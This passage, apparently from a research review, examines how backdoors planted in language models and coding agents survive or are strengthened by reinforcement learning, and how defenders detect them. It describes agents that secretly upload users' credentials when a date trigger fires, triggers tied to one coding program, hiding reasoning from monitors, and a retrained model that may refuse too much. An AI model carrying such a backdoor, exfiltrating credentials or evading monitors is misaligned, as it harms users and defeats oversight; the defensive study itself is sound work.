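The GRPO phase had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain why the backdoor survived. The method also lets the attacker shape the reward to protect the backdoor, so its results are weaker evidence about an honest developer's training than Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

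In another test, the researchers tied the backdoor to one coding program. When that program offered a particular tool, the backdoor worked in 63% of tests on the 4B model and 95% on the 9B model. It never worked when the tool was missing or the model ran in a different program. A developer who trains the model in other software would therefore not trigger the backdoor during training.

### Small updates and short runs

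Reinforcement learning may preserve backdoors because it changes a model less than supervised training does. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the more training on a new task changes a model's answers on that task, the more the model forgets its earlier abilities. Methods that learn from the model's own answers reached the same performance while changing those answers less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation between how much the answers changed and how much the model forgot was only 0.52.

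The size of the updates may matter more than where the answers come from. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the two separately while training small models to imitate larger ones, and found that the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. In *Kerkoporta*, the learning rate for GRPO was one-eightieth of the rate for supervised training, and the 4B model's 12 GRPO steps covered only 768 attempts. Zhan and colleagues compared 3,000 supervised updates with 150 steps of GRPO. In both studies, supervised training therefore had far more opportunity than GRPO to erase the backdoor.

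Hu and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss this way. Their GRPO learning rate was half their supervised learning rate, but the training clearly improved the agents' ability to write commands, and the strongest backdoor still survived intact. However, each of their tasks lasted a single turn. A fairer comparison would train copies of one backdoored model with both methods, using the same learning rate and number of updates, over a much longer run.

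### When the reward concerns the target action

Clean PPO removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. The target action was a harmful answer, and the reward model penalised harmful answers in general, so what the model learned about refusing ordinary harmful requests could carry over to requests with the trigger. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage was also safety training, but it taught the model little about which terminal commands to run.

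This explanation fits *Sleeper Agents* less well, because a reward for harmlessness should discourage insecure code. Perhaps too few of the training conversations involved code, or the backdoor was stronger than one planted with about 90 examples.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor if the attacker writes the reward. *bi-GRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to plant a jailbreak backdoor, training on paired attempts with and without the trigger. *SilentCall* tests whether reinforcement learning adds anything to supervised poisoning. Its agents behave normally until the date they are given reaches a chosen year, then upload the user's credentials alongside each legitimate tool call. The optional reinforcement learning phase, which uses GRPO, rewards the upload when the trigger is present and penalises it otherwise.

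Supervised training alone gave attack success rates of 99.6% and 99.7% on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO added at most 0.2 percentage points, so an attacker who controls supervised training may not need GRPO. Because there was so little room for improvement, these results don't show whether GRPO could strengthen a weak backdoor, such as those that remained after Zhan and colleagues' supervised training. In 161 supervised runs on the smaller model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000, whatever their share of the data.

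### Catching the malicious call

The *SilentCall* agents never mentioned the upload in their replies at ordinary settings, so a user who read only the replies would miss it. The researchers' most practical defence checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier marks suspicious calls, and a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 calls, the defence caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It added about half a second per call on average. But every malicious call in the test was the same command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the defence would catch other attacks.

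Someone with the model's weights can also look for the backdoor by making the model's choices much more random. With randomness set high, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts that lacked the trigger, whereas a model trained only on the clean data never made it. GRPO made these calls less frequent, which was the one clear benefit it gave the attacker. The researchers already knew which call to look for, but a real defender would need a more general detector.

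A third method measures how far the weights have moved from the original model. The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as models trained the same way on clean data. To make this comparison, the defender has to know the supplier's training recipe and repeat it. Standard safety benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

*Kerkoporta*'s poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger before acting. Without that reasoning, the attack success rate on unfamiliar code fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch this backdoor, though an attacker could try to train a version whose reasoning looks innocent.

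### Training a model to name its own trigger

Defenders can also use reinforcement learning to find a trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, showed a poisoned model a request it should refuse and asked it to guess what trigger would make it comply. They added each guess to ten such requests and counted how many produced the bad behaviour. They then trained the model with GRPO, using the reward

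success rate × (1 + brevity score) / 2,

where the brevity score is 1 for a single token and falls as the guess gets longer. A six-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests earns 0.75.

The defender faces the same sampling problem as many attackers, because an untrained model almost never guesses the trigger. In one run, the model guessed it 13 times, which was still too rare for it to learn the trigger. Shen and colleagues solved this by saving the best guesses and putting them into later groups in place of some of the model's own answers. This gives the defender the kind of write access to actions that Blagoev and colleagues' malicious machines had.

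They tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were at most 0.008 before GRPO and ranged from about 0.54 to 1 afterwards. The lowest of these later scores was for a trigger of one character repeated ten times, where the model found that five repetitions were enough.

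Shen and colleagues then retrained the models to behave safely when the recovered triggers appeared. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 54% to 100%, fell to 5% or less. One model's score also fell from 86.8% to 70.4% on a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the retraining may have made it refuse too much. A separate model can instead screen incoming prompts for the recovered trigger, and it did so with 89% to 100% accuracy.

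The method requires the defender to know what bad behaviour to look for, and its reward is higher for short triggers. Even if the model reproduced a long passage like the one in Guo and colleagues' attack, it could earn barely more than half the maximum reward. The model also needs supervised training first on reversed examples, in which it sees an answer and predicts the request. Those examples came from the poisoned training data. A company that suspects its own data could supply them, but a developer who has only downloaded the weights could not.
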